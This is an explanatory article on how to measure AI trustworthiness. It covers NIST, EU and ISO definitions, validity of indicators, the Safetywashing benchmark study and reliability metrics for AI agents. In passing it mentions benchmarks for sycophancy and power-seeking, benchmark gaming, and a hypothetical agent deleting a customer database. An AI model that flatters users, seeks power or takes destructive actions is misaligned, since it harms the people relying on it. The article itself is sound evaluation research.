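# Standardised metrics for AI trustworthiness: combining performance, ethical requirements and risk thresholds

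## What trustworthiness means and what a standard metric has to fix

A trustworthiness metric for artificial intelligence is a measurement, or a set of measurements with a rule for interpreting them, meant to show whether people are justified in relying on an AI system for a particular use. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays could use such a metric, as could its regulator and patients. A metric is standardised when different people who apply it to the same system can expect comparable results. No single metric of this kind is generally accepted. Institutions disagree about which qualities to include, researchers disagree about how to measure them, and most published frameworks leave it to their users to decide what level a system must reach.

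### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing being trusted. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), which reviews how several disciplines use the terms, finds that philosophers and psychologists accept this distinction and agree that both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task. A programmer might sensibly rely on an AI assistant to rename variables but not to write the code that handles passwords.

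Ideally, people trust trustworthy systems and no others, but in practice they err in both directions. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) uses "overtrust" for confidence that a system does not merit and "undertrust" for the rejection of a system that is safe and reliable. Lee and See, whose work on automation much of this literature follows, called trust "calibrated" when a user's confidence matches what the system can and cannot do. Making a system safer does not by itself calibrate trust, because people who do not understand the system may still accept it blindly or reject it outright.

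A survey of users cannot serve as a trustworthiness metric. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that users may misjudge the system, in which case the survey records their misjudgement. Users may tend to overrate AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Framing Risk* (2023) that people may assume these systems work well in all settings, and that they often see them as more objective than humans, whether or not that is correct. Comparing users' beliefs about a system with its actual trustworthiness would require a good measure of each. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, finds that researchers have named the components of actual and perceived trustworthiness but still lack concrete measures and numerical values for aligning the two.

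Some philosophers object to the phrase "trustworthy AI". People rely on a lift, but they don't trust it the way they trust a friend, and when it breaks down they feel annoyed, not betrayed. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) takes up this distinction between reliance and trust, and concludes that talk of trustworthy AI adds to the habit of treating machines as if they were human. On a stricter view, only people and institutions can deserve trust, so the phrase is at best shorthand for good governance of the machine. The objection to the word is fair, but it matters less for measurement, because a hospital still has to decide whether to rely on a piece of software, and evidence can inform that decision whatever one calls it. In this weaker sense, trustworthiness is the degree to which reliance on a system is justified for a stated use.

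The nearest thing to an official definition comes from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish jointly as ISO/IEC TS 5723. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", so a system that works perfectly but that nobody can check would fall short. The notes add that different characteristics need checking in different sectors and products, and that "verifiable" covers both measurement and demonstration by objective evidence.

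The weakness of this definition is the word "expectations". An insurer and a claimant expect different things of the same claims software, and low expectations are easy to meet. To measure trustworthiness by this definition, someone has to specify which qualities people are entitled to expect.

### Two lists of qualities

Two public bodies have written especially influential lists of what makes AI trustworthy, each with seven items. NIST's list is in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which is a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, wrote the other, which appears in the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

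| Subject | NIST | European Commission's expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Working correctly and safely | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Openness and responsibility | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency; accountability |
| Personal data | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Equal treatment | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
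| Human control | No separate item | Human agency and oversight |
| Wider effects | No separate item | Societal and environmental well-being |

The European list is wider, covering whether a system leaves people able to make informed decisions and how it affects society, the environment and future generations. NIST covers some of this under other headings (its account of safety includes the ability to shut a system down, for instance) but has no separate item for it. NIST's list is more detailed on the technical side, with three items where the European list has one.

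The lists also differ in how their items relate to each other. The European group presents seven requirements that a system should meet to count as trustworthy. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for the other characteristics, and accepts that the others will rarely all apply in every setting. It asks organisations to balance the characteristics against each other, but also holds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". These two pieces of advice conflict when calculating a score, because balancing lets a strength offset a weakness, which a weakest-link rule forbids.

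Other lists of trustworthiness characteristics overlap only partly. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, compared the NIST and European lists with three from the research literature, including those of TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, two test suites for language models. Fairness and privacy appear in all five lists, accountability in four, and human oversight only in the European one. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists 15 characteristics, including accountability and usability but not fairness, as examples rather than a complete set.

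Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since the qualities that matter depend on the context of use, meaning the system's users, tasks and setting and the people it affects. Steinle gives the example of an alarm for intruders in a computer network, where even a perfectly accurate warning is useless if it comes too late. None of the five lists includes timeliness. Explainability, a desirable quality on most of the lists, can be a liability where attackers can use the explanations to copy a model or extract private data from it.

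Politics also affects how trustworthiness is defined. According to the notice that now heads NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency is revising the framework, and the White House has told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In Europe, the preamble to the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, restates the seven requirements as non-binding principles.

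Both lists mix technical qualities with ethical ones, and success on the ethical side is often called "ethical alignment". For the purposes of a metric, a system is ethically aligned to the extent that it meets the ethical requirements someone has stated for its use. This is wider than the usual meaning of alignment in AI research, which is getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Many of the ethical requirements concern the organisation around the model, so asking a language model about its values is not enough to check them. The European guidelines call for accessible redress when something goes wrong, for access regardless of disability, and for telling people that they are dealing with a machine. A benefits office's system would fail the redress requirement if the office offered no way to appeal, even if its chatbot answered every question about discrimination impeccably.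 *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) collects rival definitions of trustworthiness, and the one that uses the phrase "ethical alignment" also includes public supervision and regulation. TrustLLM and DecodingTrust also count "machine ethics" as only one quality among several, next to fairness and privacy.

### Two systems, each 95% accurate

High accuracy is not enough to make a system trustworthy, as an invented example shows. A housing office tests two systems that decide whether applicants qualify for support. The test uses 1,000 past applications, 800 from people who wrote in their first language and 200 from people who wrote in a second one. Each system gets 50 cases wrong, so each is 95% accurate.

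System A makes 40 errors in the larger group and 10 in the smaller, an error rate of 5% in both. System B makes 2 errors in the larger group and 48 in the smaller, so its error rate is 0.25% for first-language applicants and 24% for second-language applicants. The headline figure does not show this gap, but breaking results down by group does. NIST recommends realistic test sets for every accuracy measurement, but says only that measurements "may include" such a breakdown.

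Even the breakdown does not distinguish wrongly refusing a family from wrongly paying one, or show whether the system leaks personal data. Steinle therefore uses "performance" only for competence at a task, as measured by accuracy and similar figures, and treats trustworthiness as a broader judgement that depends partly on performance.

In this example, overall accuracy and the gap between the two error rates are indicators, which are observable quantities that people take as evidence about a quality they cannot observe directly, such as fairness. An indicator has construct validity if it captures the quality it is named after. A profile reports several indicators side by side. System B's profile would show 95% accuracy and an error gap of 23.75 percentage points.

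A composite score merges the indicators into one number by a stated rule. Suppose the rule is to subtract the gap from 100 and average the result with the accuracy. System A then scores 97.5 and System B about 85.6. The ranking is clear and probably right. But a third system that got 28.75% of cases wrong in both groups would also score about 85.6, so the score alone cannot distinguish a system that fails one group from one that is mediocre for everyone. The profile keeps that information, but when one candidate is more accurate and another is fairer, it does not by itself show which to choose. Steinle gives this as the reason for wanting a single score.

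### Risk and the risk threshold

An error rate measures only part of a risk. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. NIST's definition is nearly the same, but it allows consequences to be good as well as bad. In the housing office, a second-language applicant faces a 24% chance of a wrong decision from System B. That risk is modest if a wrong decision means a week's delay, but grave if it means eviction. Tests can supply the probability, but judging the severity requires knowing what happens to people afterwards.

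Neither definition gives a formula for the combination. The usual choice is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which makes a 10% chance of losing €1,000 equal to a 1% chance of losing €10,000, because both average €100. Someone who could not survive the larger loss would not regard them as equal. Other harms are hard to quantify at all. According to *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, the AI Act's definition of risk implies a quantity, but the Act applies it to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement. It is hard to say how many late payments equal one unlawful act of discrimination, and designers who build an answer into a metric are making a moral choice, even if they don't notice it.

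A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, or of an indicator that stands in for it, at which a decision changes. The housing office might reject any system with an error rate above 10% in either group. System A would then pass and System B would fail, although they are equally accurate. The 10% figure reflects the office's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept for the benefit it expects. NIST declines to prescribe a tolerance, on the grounds that acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and changes over time. It also notes that the people a system may harm are not always its users. This is a difficulty with letting organisations set their own tolerance, since the office would choose the threshold but the errors would affect the applicants.

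### What a standard can fix

Drink-driving law is a useful comparison because it sets four separate things: what is measured (alcohol in the body), how drivers are tested, the scale for the result, and the limit. Countries can agree on the first three and still choose different limits.

A standard for AI trustworthiness can fix the same four things: the definitions, the test procedure, the scale and the pass mark. For the housing office, the definitions would specify what counts as an error and who belongs to which group. The procedure would specify which applications go into the test, how many, and who decides the right answers. The scale might be the error rate in the worst-served group, the gap between groups, or a score out of 100. The pass mark would be the 10%. Whether the law requires anyone to follow the standard is a separate question.

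Existing documents tend to cover definitions most fully, procedure only partly and the pass mark hardly at all. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness. Vocabulary* (2022) only defines terms, and it gives several of them more than one definition. It defines "reliability" in cybersecurity as consistent intended behaviour and results, but for systems in general as the ability to perform without failure for a given time under given conditions. Only the second definition requires a tester to state a period and a set of conditions. The definitions may also change, since the British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the vocabulary as current but under review.

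NIST borrows several of these definitions and advises organisations to use test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, document their methods, and continue testing or monitoring after deployment. It leaves the choice of specific metrics and of "the precise threshold values" to human judgement. The European expert group turned its requirements into a checklist, which it tried out on volunteers in the second half of 2019 and published in final form in July 2020. Developers and deployers all answer the same questions, but they are assessing themselves and have the most to gain from a good result.

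There are decent reasons for not setting a pass mark. An error rate that would be tolerable in a film recommender would be unacceptable in a housing office, and a body that writes for every sector can hardly set one figure for both. But without a pass mark, two offices can follow the same framework exactly, test System B, get the same 24%, and reach opposite decisions.

But the test procedure is arguably the more urgent gap. NIST reports that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and in a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed transforming how people measure AI trustworthiness among its current aims. The meaning of a pass mark depends on the other three parts. If the housing office announced its 10% limit without specifying which applications go into the test, a vendor could bring System B under the limit by testing it on easy cases.

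## Turning a broad quality into measurable indicators

Once someone had decided to compare the housing office's error rates, calculating them was easy. Deciding what to measure is harder, and social scientists have worked on that problem for decades because democracy and ideology, like trustworthiness, can't be observed directly.

### Fairness in lending, step by step

In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published a widely used scheme with four levels: a broad concept with all the meanings people attach to it, a precise definition, indicators, and scores for individual cases. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to generative AI. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) uses it to locate errors, which arise when one level does not match another. A hypothetical bank that wants to know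 whether its loan system is fair would go through the levels as follows.

"Fairness in lending" is a broad concept. It could mean the same rules for everyone, access to credit in poor districts, interest rates that don't exploit people, or equal treatment of women and men, so it can't be measured until it is defined more precisely.

The bank defines fairness precisely as an equal chance of refusal for women and men who would repay a personal loan. This is one of several rival definitions, and it leaves out interest rates, loan sizes and every other group.

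The bank will run the new system on old loans, because it already knows their outcomes, and compare the system's refusal rates for women and men who repaid. It counts a loan as repaid if no payment was more than 90 days late over two years.

**Observed scores.** The test covers 1,000 women and 1,000 men who repaid. The new system would have refused 12% of the women (120) and 8% of the men (80), a gap of four percentage points.

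Writing the levels down separately shows what people are disagreeing about. A customer who complains that women pay higher interest is disputing the definition, so better data will not resolve her complaint. A statistician might dispute the procedure, because the old loans exclude everyone the bank turned away. If the old rules were harsher on women, the women who were approved were unusually strong applicants, and the gap among all applicants could be wider than four points. The bank could settle that dispute with a better sample.

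Wallach and colleagues argue that this separation also lets people without technical training join the debate over definitions. They write that machine learning researchers often seem to jump straight from the broad concept to the test. Two well-known tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers but gave them only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as one.

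### Two published schemes

The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, published the values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO) model in 2020. VDE issued a specification based on it in 2022. The model divides a value such as transparency into criteria, for instance disclosure of where the data came from. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions such as "Does the developer document the origin of the training data?" The observables are the possible answers, ranked in this case from comprehensive logging to no documentation. The output is a profile with a letter grade for each value, similar to the energy label on a fridge.

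VCIO can handle requirements that error rates can't measure. For example, the bank could ask whether a refused applicant can appeal to a human, and grade the answer. The grades are still judgements, and someone has to decide how much worse a partial record is than a full one, but an outsider can read the criteria for each grade.

ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, extends an existing international model of software quality with characteristics that matter for AI, including robustness, transparency and an operator's ability to intervene. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058, gives guidance on evaluating a system against the model. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, draws on a more general standard, ISO/IEC 25040, to add a scoring method. Testers first write a "quality rating module", which records the measures, the test environment and the acceptable range. They then take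 the measurements, rate each quality, and rate the qualities together. The result can be a score, which Trenta recommends for industry and users, or a pass or fail, which is enough for certification.

Trenta checked several existing evaluation projects against this approach and judged them all compliant. One was HELM, a large Stanford test suite for language models, in which Trenta counts 13 characteristics and 57 measures. Another was Papers with Code, a repository of published results, which passed even though it has no rating across several qualities. This suggests that the standards constrain the form of an evaluation more than its content. Trenta notes that an organisation can always define its own quality model and measures, and that products can generally be compared only "locally". For example, two banks could both follow ISO/IEC 25059 and publish fairness figures that cannot be compared.

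### From legal duties to indicators: a hospital pilot

In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, De Santis and Esposito (2025) started from legal and procedural duties. They took five requirements from the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act and five from ISO/IEC 42005, a standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. A matrix links each requirement to at least one metric. Human oversight, for example, is measured by "human oversight latency", the median time between a recommendation appearing on a clinician's screen and the clinician's recorded response. Continuous monitoring is measured in part by the time between detecting drift in the data and responding to it.

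They applied the matrix to a pilot of a clinical decision-support system, with simulated heavy workloads and missing data. Under heavy load, clinicians took longer to respond than the accepted limit. The system explained its common recommendations well but only partly explained its unusual ones, which clinicians most need explained. Its uptime was normal, but it recovered poorly from errors and handled incomplete data poorly. An accuracy test alone would not have revealed the slow responses or incomplete explanations.

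The evidence is thin, though. The paper reports these results only in words and gives neither the response times nor the limit they exceeded. It describes the system in one place as an aid to emergency triage and in another as a predictor of diabetes in healthy people. It also treats ISO/IEC 42005 as a management-system standard, but its reference list gives the title as "AI System Impact Assessment", so the clause numbers in its cross-references need checking.

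The matrix also shows how a metric can cover only part of a requirement. Contestability means that people can challenge a decision, but the metric for it is the share of recommendations that come with an adequate explanation. In the pilot, common recommendations had explanations, yet clinicians had no way to record why they had overruled one. The oversight metric has a similar problem, since a clinician who approves everything within a second would score perfectly. De Santis and Esposito acknowledge that the choice of metrics still depends on expert interpretation.

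### Testing the measure itself

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the quality it is named after. Researchers collect several kinds of evidence for it because no single calculation can establish it. The table applies four common tests of validity, along with reliability, to the bank's four-point gap.

| Test | Question it answers | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else? | Can a fairness measure ignore interest rates? |
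| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same quality? | Do systems with a large gap also do badly when testers submit matched applications from women and men? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other qualities? | Does the gap simply follow overall accuracy? |
| Predictive validity | Does it forecast something outside the test that should go with the quality? | Do women later win more complaints against systems with a large gap? |
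| Reliability | Does repeating the measurement give much the same result? | Does a second sample of old loans also give a gap of about four points? |

Reliability here is a property of the measurement, whereas in the NIST and ISO/IEC lists it is a property of the system. A measure can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. For example, the bank might get four points every time but be measuring the wrong thing. Validity also depends on the use. Wallach and colleagues point out that a measure good enough for one population or purpose needs checking again before anyone applies it to another.

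Many published benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) come with little of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because agreement between reviewers of the same article was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

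### The safetywashing study

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes convergent and discriminant validity as the core of the original idea of construct validity. The best-known discriminant test of AI safety benchmarks is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, July 2024), which examined whether the benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general capability. If they did not, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice the study calls "safetywashing".

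The researchers began with 12 tests of general capability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and combined them into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which models differ most. Among the 26 chat models in the study, the capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. The researchers then used rank correlation to compare the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer behaviour. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

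| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −0.37 |
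| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The 71% figure implies that a typical capability test correlates with the combined capability score at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. So ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved almost exactly like two more capability tests. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to the study, says that around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

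A high correlation means that the safety score adds little information, because the capability ranking already predicts most of the safety ranking. Squaring the correlation gives a rough measure of the overlap. For ETHICS, 0.82 squared is 0.67, so capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the models' ranks. The remaining third reflects whatever else ETHICS measures, plus random error. For Discrim-Eval, the overlap is only about 11%.

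A quality can still matter when its benchmark scores correlate with capability. A more capable model may in fact repeat fewer falsehoods, and a hospital should care about that. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues note; a score based on coin tosses would have a correlation near zero. The sycophancy scores are also partly predictable from capability, but their correlation is strongly negative. More capable models did worse, so nobody could present a larger model as an improvement on that benchmark.

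The result can depend on the choice of indicator, even for a single quality. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, in two ways on the same language test. The root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 because it combines calibration with how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, but across models it mostly shows which is more accurate.

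### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and partly confirmed the 2024 result. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind, though the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

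Ren and colleagues found the bias benchmarks they evaluated generally not prone to safetywashing, though they warned about some versions, including the BBQ questions that give enough information to answer. Desai and colleagues later found that overall accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Recent commercial model releases often report this accuracy score as their only bias result, so a buyer may mistake a reasoning score for a measure of bias.

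Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often disagree with each other, a problem the 2024 study had not looked for. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias, the correlations between benchmarks were frequently close to zero or negative. In one analysis, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, since a quality like bias may have several unrelated parts, but it does mean that a safe result on a bias benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark was used.

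Capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as tests within either group agreed with each other, so difficulty telling one quality from another is not limited to safety benchmarks.

A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. A smaller study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), examined tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. In one of the tests, R-Judge, a model labels records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. When the researchers scored 20 models' answers by accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test. The correlation fell to 0.16 when they scored the same answers only by how often a model recognised safe records as safe.

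R-Judge's official score is also flawed, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would outscore five of the 21 real models with valid results. The score is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are right. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so the program would catch all of them and be right 53% of the time, giving it an F1 score of 0.69.

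Wang and colleagues also reported that an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another safety test disappeared with more models. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. Correlations from a few dozen models, including those in the 2024 study, can likewise depend on which models are in the sample.

### Flaws beyond validity

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and groups their complaints under nine headings. These are weak construct validity, poor documentation of the data, neglect of social context, narrow scope, commercial pressure, gaming, benchmarks that become standard because people cite them rather than because they are suitable, tests that become too easy as models improve, and risks that nobody has thought to test for.

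One of their cases concerns a model that seemed very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. It had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Its high score on the full set of images did not show whether it could find a collapsed lung that no doctor had treated yet.

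The reliability of a benchmark is often unknown. In one study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

Eriksson and colleagues looked for criticism, so their review cannot show how common each flaw is, and they do not claim that it is exhaustive. Their conclusion still matters for standardisation, because they doubt that regulators necessarily need standard benchmarks and call instead for standard ways of judging whether a benchmark deserves trust. The validity tests would be an obvious part of that, since a common fairness benchmark without them could give every bank the same wrong number.

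### Can indicators capture ethical qualities at all?

Eriksson and colleagues report some critics' argument that better indicators would not solve the problem, because bias and fairness are so contested and changeable that any benchmark for them produces a false sense of certainty. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), however, say in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, that metrics can express technical principles such as robustness and partly social ones such as algorithmic fairness. They do not claim this for social principles such as accountability.

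The hospital pilot partly supports this objection. Its impact assessment lists human dignity among the rights at risk, because an automated score might override a clinician's judgement of an individual patient. Its metrics for these rights are an index of sensitivity to context and an index of how many kinds of people the developers consulted. Neither would show whether staff had begun to treat a patient as a score.

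The usual defence of indicators is that people will judge these qualities anyway. A bank manager who feels that the bank's lending is fair has also chosen a definition of fairness, some cases to think about and a standard, but nobody else can inspect those choices. An undocumented judgement like this is no easier to check than a bad indicator, and is usually harder. Wallach and colleagues argue that writing assumptions down makes it easier for everyone, including the person who holds them, to question their validity.

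The reply is persuasive, but it supports documentation more than numbers. A graded answer under VCIO, or a written finding on whether appeals actually change decisions, would serve just as well as a percentage. Numbers also have side effects. Wallach and colleagues observe that choosing which social groups to measure makes the others a lower priority. If the bank publishes its four-point gap between women and men, it should also state which groups it did not examine, such as disabled applicants.

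## Measuring technical performance and reliability

Technical performance is the easiest part of trustworthiness to measure, because testers can usually check whether an answer is right. But the ranking of two systems can depend on which errors the testers count, and testers can learn little from a good average about how a system will behave from one day to the next.

### One test, four numbers

Suppose a hospital tests software on 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which show a collapsed lung. A confusion matrix sets the software's answers against the truth:

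| | Software flags it | Software does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No collapsed lung | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. Recall is the share of real cases that the software finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of patients without the condition whom the software correctly clears (855 of 950, or 90%), which gives 85%.

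A program that never flagged anybody would get 950 images right. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the real software's 89.5%, but it would miss every collapsed lung. Its recall would therefore be zero and its balanced accuracy 50%, no better than a coin toss. Accuracy can mislead in this way whenever one group of cases is much larger than the other.

Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common the condition is. On a specialist ward where half of 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung, the same software would raise 400 correct warnings and 50 false ones, so its precision would be 89%. That figure is accurate for the ward, but a vendor who quoted it to a general hospital would mislead the buyer, because collapsed lungs are rarer there and a larger share of the warnings would be false.

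ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification, standardises this kind of test for machine learning systems that sort cases into classes. It defines the common measures for tasks with two classes, several classes, or several labels per case. It also covers the conditions for a fair comparison, such as keeping test data out of the training data. Two vendors who follow it should calculate recall the same way, but the hospital still has to decide whether 80% is enough.

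### Confidence and changed conditions

Many systems also give a confidence score with each answer, which a hospital might use to decide which answers a doctor should check. Suppose an assistant answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 40 right (80%), then answers another 50 with 30% confidence and gets 20 right (40%). Its confidence differs from its accuracy by ten percentage points in each group. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, so here it is 0.10.

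The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The assistant's score over the 100 questions is 0.21.

A second assistant also gets 60 questions right but states 60% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first assistant's. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score takes account of discrimination, which is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

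Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change. The simplest measure divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy. This ratio is meaningful only alongside the normal accuracy, because an inaccurate system can score higher than an accurate one. A system that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, while one that falls from 20% to 19% scores 0.95 despite being wrong about four times in five.

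### Twelve metrics for AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, so it can fail in more ways than a classifier. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control, and identifies four recurring concerns: consistency (behaving the same way under the same conditions), robustness (coping with changed conditions), predictability (knowing when failure is likely) and safety (limiting the damage from failure). It turns these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

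| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in their mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that differ between two runs' sequences |
| | Resources | e to the power of −v, where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar resources relative to the mean |
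| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
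| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over the tasks that had one |

Outcome consistency measures only whether repeated runs of the same task agree. If an agent handles the same refund request five times and succeeds three times, its success rate p is 0.6 and its score on that task is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Four successes give 0.36, and either five successes or five failures give 1. The formula comes from the variance of pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

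The first version of the paper used a different, incorrect formula. It relied on a variance estimate that statisticians use to infer something about a population from a small sample. With three successes in five, that estimate is 0.30. The formula divided it by p(1 − p), which is 0.24, and subtracted the result from 1, giving −0.25, which the researchers rounded up to zero. Every task with mixed results therefore scored zero, even one with four successes in five.

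Four readers spotted the mistake, and the team's results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, now uses the corrected formula. Earlier figures still circulate. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, put outcome consistency at 30% to 75%. The tracker's current range is 55% to 87%, for a slightly different set of models.

### Why safety stays out of the average

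For the safety metrics, a language model reads the record of each task and looks for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. The worst violation in a task gets a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average weight of those violations, and the safety score is 1 minus the risk.

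As with the €1,000 and €10,000 losses, multiplying frequency by severity can make unequal harms look equal. An agent that commits four minor violations in 100 tasks has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, and so does one that commits a single violation by deleting a customer database (0.01 × 1). Both have a safety score of 0.99.

Averaging safety with the other dimensions would make the deleted database even harder to notice in the results. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the deletion would lower that score by only 0.0025, and slightly steadier running costs could offset the drop. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately, so that an average does not hide rare but severe failures. They acknowledge that, as a result, their overall reliability score leaves out part of what people mean by reliability.

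Reporting safety separately only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. The second-ranked agent on Princeton's tracker has a safety score of 0.97, which combines a compliance score of 0.94 with a harm severity score of only 0.47. The low severity score means that its rule violations were of about medium severity on average. A buyer would learn more from the compliance and harm severity scores than from the combined score.

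### Did reliability keep up with accuracy?

The final study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 (GPT-5.2 appears in two settings). It uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study uses only the other 26.

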